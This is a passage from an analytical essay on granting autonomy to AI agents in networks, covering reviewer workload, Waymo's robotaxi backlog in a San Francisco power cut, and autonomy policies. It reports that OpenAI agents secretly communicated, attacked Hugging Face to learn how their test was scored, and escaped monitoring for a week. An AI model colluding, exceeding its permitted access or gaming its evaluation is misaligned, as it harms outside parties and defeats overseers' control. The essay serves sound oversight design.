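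These roles describe the agent's relationship with its own user. A company whose server receives a request from the agent has no role in the scheme, although the agent's actions may harm it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures that could also help such outsiders. An identifier would show that an AI agent is involved and could point to whoever is running it. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop problematic activity, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct it later.

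Identifiers are the most useful of these for a network, because without them a server's owner may not know whom to contact about an agent. But an agent's developer or user has to attach the identifier, and the people most likely to cause harm have the least reason to do so. Logs also raise privacy problems, since the log of an agent that handles someone's email reveals much about that person's life. Chan and colleagues also discuss users who run agents on their own computers, where no central provider can keep the logs.

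Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how much autonomy users gave Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. The data cover only one company's product. Programmers can also undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their code, so people may grant less autonomy to agents that act on a power grid.

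### How many agents can one person approve?

Approval takes time, and there is less of it than designers tend to assume. Suppose 40 agents each send three requests an hour, and a careful review takes one minute. The reviews need

40 × 3 × 1 = 120 minutes of attention per hour,

which is twice what one person has. If the same person tries to handle them all, each request gets 30 seconds, and the reviewer has no break.

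If each agent sends only one review request an hour, the reviews take 40 minutes and one person can do them. But the agents then take 80 actions an hour without review, and somebody has to decide which actions to leave unreviewed. If the agents decide, they will not request review of an action whose danger they have failed to notice.

Even 40 minutes of work in an hour causes some waiting. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time s, the average wait before a review starts is

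W = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. At 40 requests an hour, ρ is 2/3 and the average wait is one minute. At 54 an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 4.5 minutes. A designer who fills the reviewer's hour for the sake of efficiency therefore gets slow answers.

The formula also assumes that the agents' requests are independent. If a single disturbance makes all 40 agents send requests at once, the last one waits 39 minutes, even though the hourly total is no higher. To answer them all within two minutes, the company would need 20 reviewers, most of whom would be idle for the rest of the hour.

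### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges "a concentrated spike" in requests, a backlog, and delayed responses that added to congestion.

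According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that dark signals did not cause all the stops, since ordinary congestion can also cause them.

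Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, close to the ratio in the example above. This ratio can work on a normal day because the assistants answer questions and do not watch the cars continuously. Outsiders cannot check how much spare capacity it leaves, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants intervene, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

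The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The hotline had the same weakness as the remote assistants, because the power cut that stranded the cars also caused a surge of calls about them. SFMTA concedes that it cannot easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and it has no access to the detailed records of where and for how long the cars stopped.

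Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. To fix the problem, Waymo gave the cars more autonomy. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals, as a Waymo manager explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert.

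One person's decision about a region can replace hundreds of decisions about single cars, and it depends on information that no single request contains. However, the cars then lose a human check when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that this trade-off is reasonable for dark traffic signals, but it would be worse for a disturbance that the cars handle badly.

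### Agents that communicate

The cars in San Francisco got in one another's way without coordinating, but AI agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

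OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened because its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Monitoring agents one at a time can miss harmful behaviour that is apparent only when their actions are viewed together.

### Autonomy earned by transparency

One policy is to let agents act alone only as far as people can understand how they make decisions. Its main advantage is that engineers can find a fault before it causes harm, even in conditions that no test has covered. Farrell and colleagues note that systems built from explicit rules and symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify than systems that learn from data, although the latter usually work better on large problems.

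*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li et al., 2025) argues that without a model of how a learned system behaves, engineers can only test it statistically, and calls it "unthinkable" to build such systems into highly critical autonomous equipment. This position is notable because all of Sifakis's co-authors work for Huawei, which sells network equipment. The paper proposes combining AI with conventional components in an architecture that engineers can analyse.

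The overvoltage relay is the best argument against granting agents autonomy according to how well engineers understand them. An engineer can understand a relay completely, so this policy would give it full autonomy. Yet relays like this helped bring down the Spanish grid, because engineers can understand every part of a network and still fail to foresee how the parts will interact.

Explanations can also mislead, because an LLM can give a plausible reason for a decision that depended on something else. The experiments on automated advice showed that people may accept a wrong recommendation even when the display reveals the error. An explanation should therefore count in an agent's favour only if people have used such explanations to catch its mistakes. Otherwise, an operator may reject a more reliable controller for one that only has better explanations.

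### Autonomy limited by reversibility and reach

An operator can instead limit the damage an agent can do, whatever its reasoning. If an agent's changes affect at most 2,000 customers and the operator can undo them within five minutes, a bad change costs at most

2,000 × 5 = 10,000 customer-minutes

of service. Nobody has to predict how the agent might fail. The policy also saves reviewers' time, because small, reversible changes can go ahead without approval.

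A limit on the loss each agent can cause is only as good as the estimate of how far the agent's actions reach. Disconnecting one rooftop solar system is a tiny, reversible action, but thousands of them disconnecting together helped to unbalance a national grid. If each agent is limited to a loss of 10,000 customer-minutes and 100 agents make the same mistake at once, the total can reach a million, although every agent has kept to its limit. It would help to have a shared limit as well. For example, if a controller allows only five agents to have recent, unconfirmed changes in force at any time, the most they can lose together is 50,000 customer-minutes.

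Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. Amazon's services took many more hours to recover after engineers had restored the DNS records, and a failed emergency call may be impossible to put right. A more basic objection is that some of the tasks that most need automation are neither small nor reversible. Operators cannot hold a country's voltage steady by hand in the final seconds before a collapse, so a policy that reserved every far-reaching action for people would leave the grid unprotected.

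### Autonomy granted on measured reliability

Doctors prescribe some medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. By the same reasoning, an operator could grant autonomy to an opaque agent that makes fewer mistakes than the people or the simpler program it replaces. Refusing would mean accepting more failures in exchange for better explanations, and the customers who lose service might not think that worthwhile.

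The evidence has to be extensive, however. If an agent makes n independent changes without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3/n.

After an agent makes 3,000 faultless changes, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 changes a day would fail about once a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million faultless changes, which would take this agent more than eight years.

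A fleet of 1,000 such agents would need only three days, but those days are unlikely to include a major power cut. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the agents will work. Identical agents tend to fail together when they face the same disturbance, so their combined record is little evidence of how the fleet would perform in a major one. For instance, safely crossing a junction without power does not test whether the fleet can keep moving when hundreds of cars need help.

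An update can also make years of an agent's results irrelevant, and agents may try to influence how they are measured. METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. A score is poor evidence of reliability if the agent is trying to raise its score instead of doing the task.

### Choosing between the policies

The best starting point for most agents is to limit how much of the network they can affect and to restrict actions that can't be undone, because these limits still contain the damage if an explanation is misleading or a test record is unrepresentative. The limits have to apply to the whole fleet as well as to each agent. A good record is a sound reason to loosen them, provided that the tests included shared disturbances and other companies' agents, and that the limits are tightened again after a major update.

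For these agents, a full account of each decision matters less than fleet-wide signals, such as a sudden rise in requests or unexpected traffic between agents. Waymo added such an alert only after the power cut.

The order of priorities changes for a task such as controlling a national grid's voltage, where the automation has to act widely and within seconds, and a failure would do too much damage for engineers to learn by trial and error. Limiting the automation's reach would defeat its purpose, and engineers cannot collect a realistic record of near-collapses. It is then worth accepting somewhat worse everyday performance to use a simple rule that engineers can analyse completely, in combination with the other rules on the grid.
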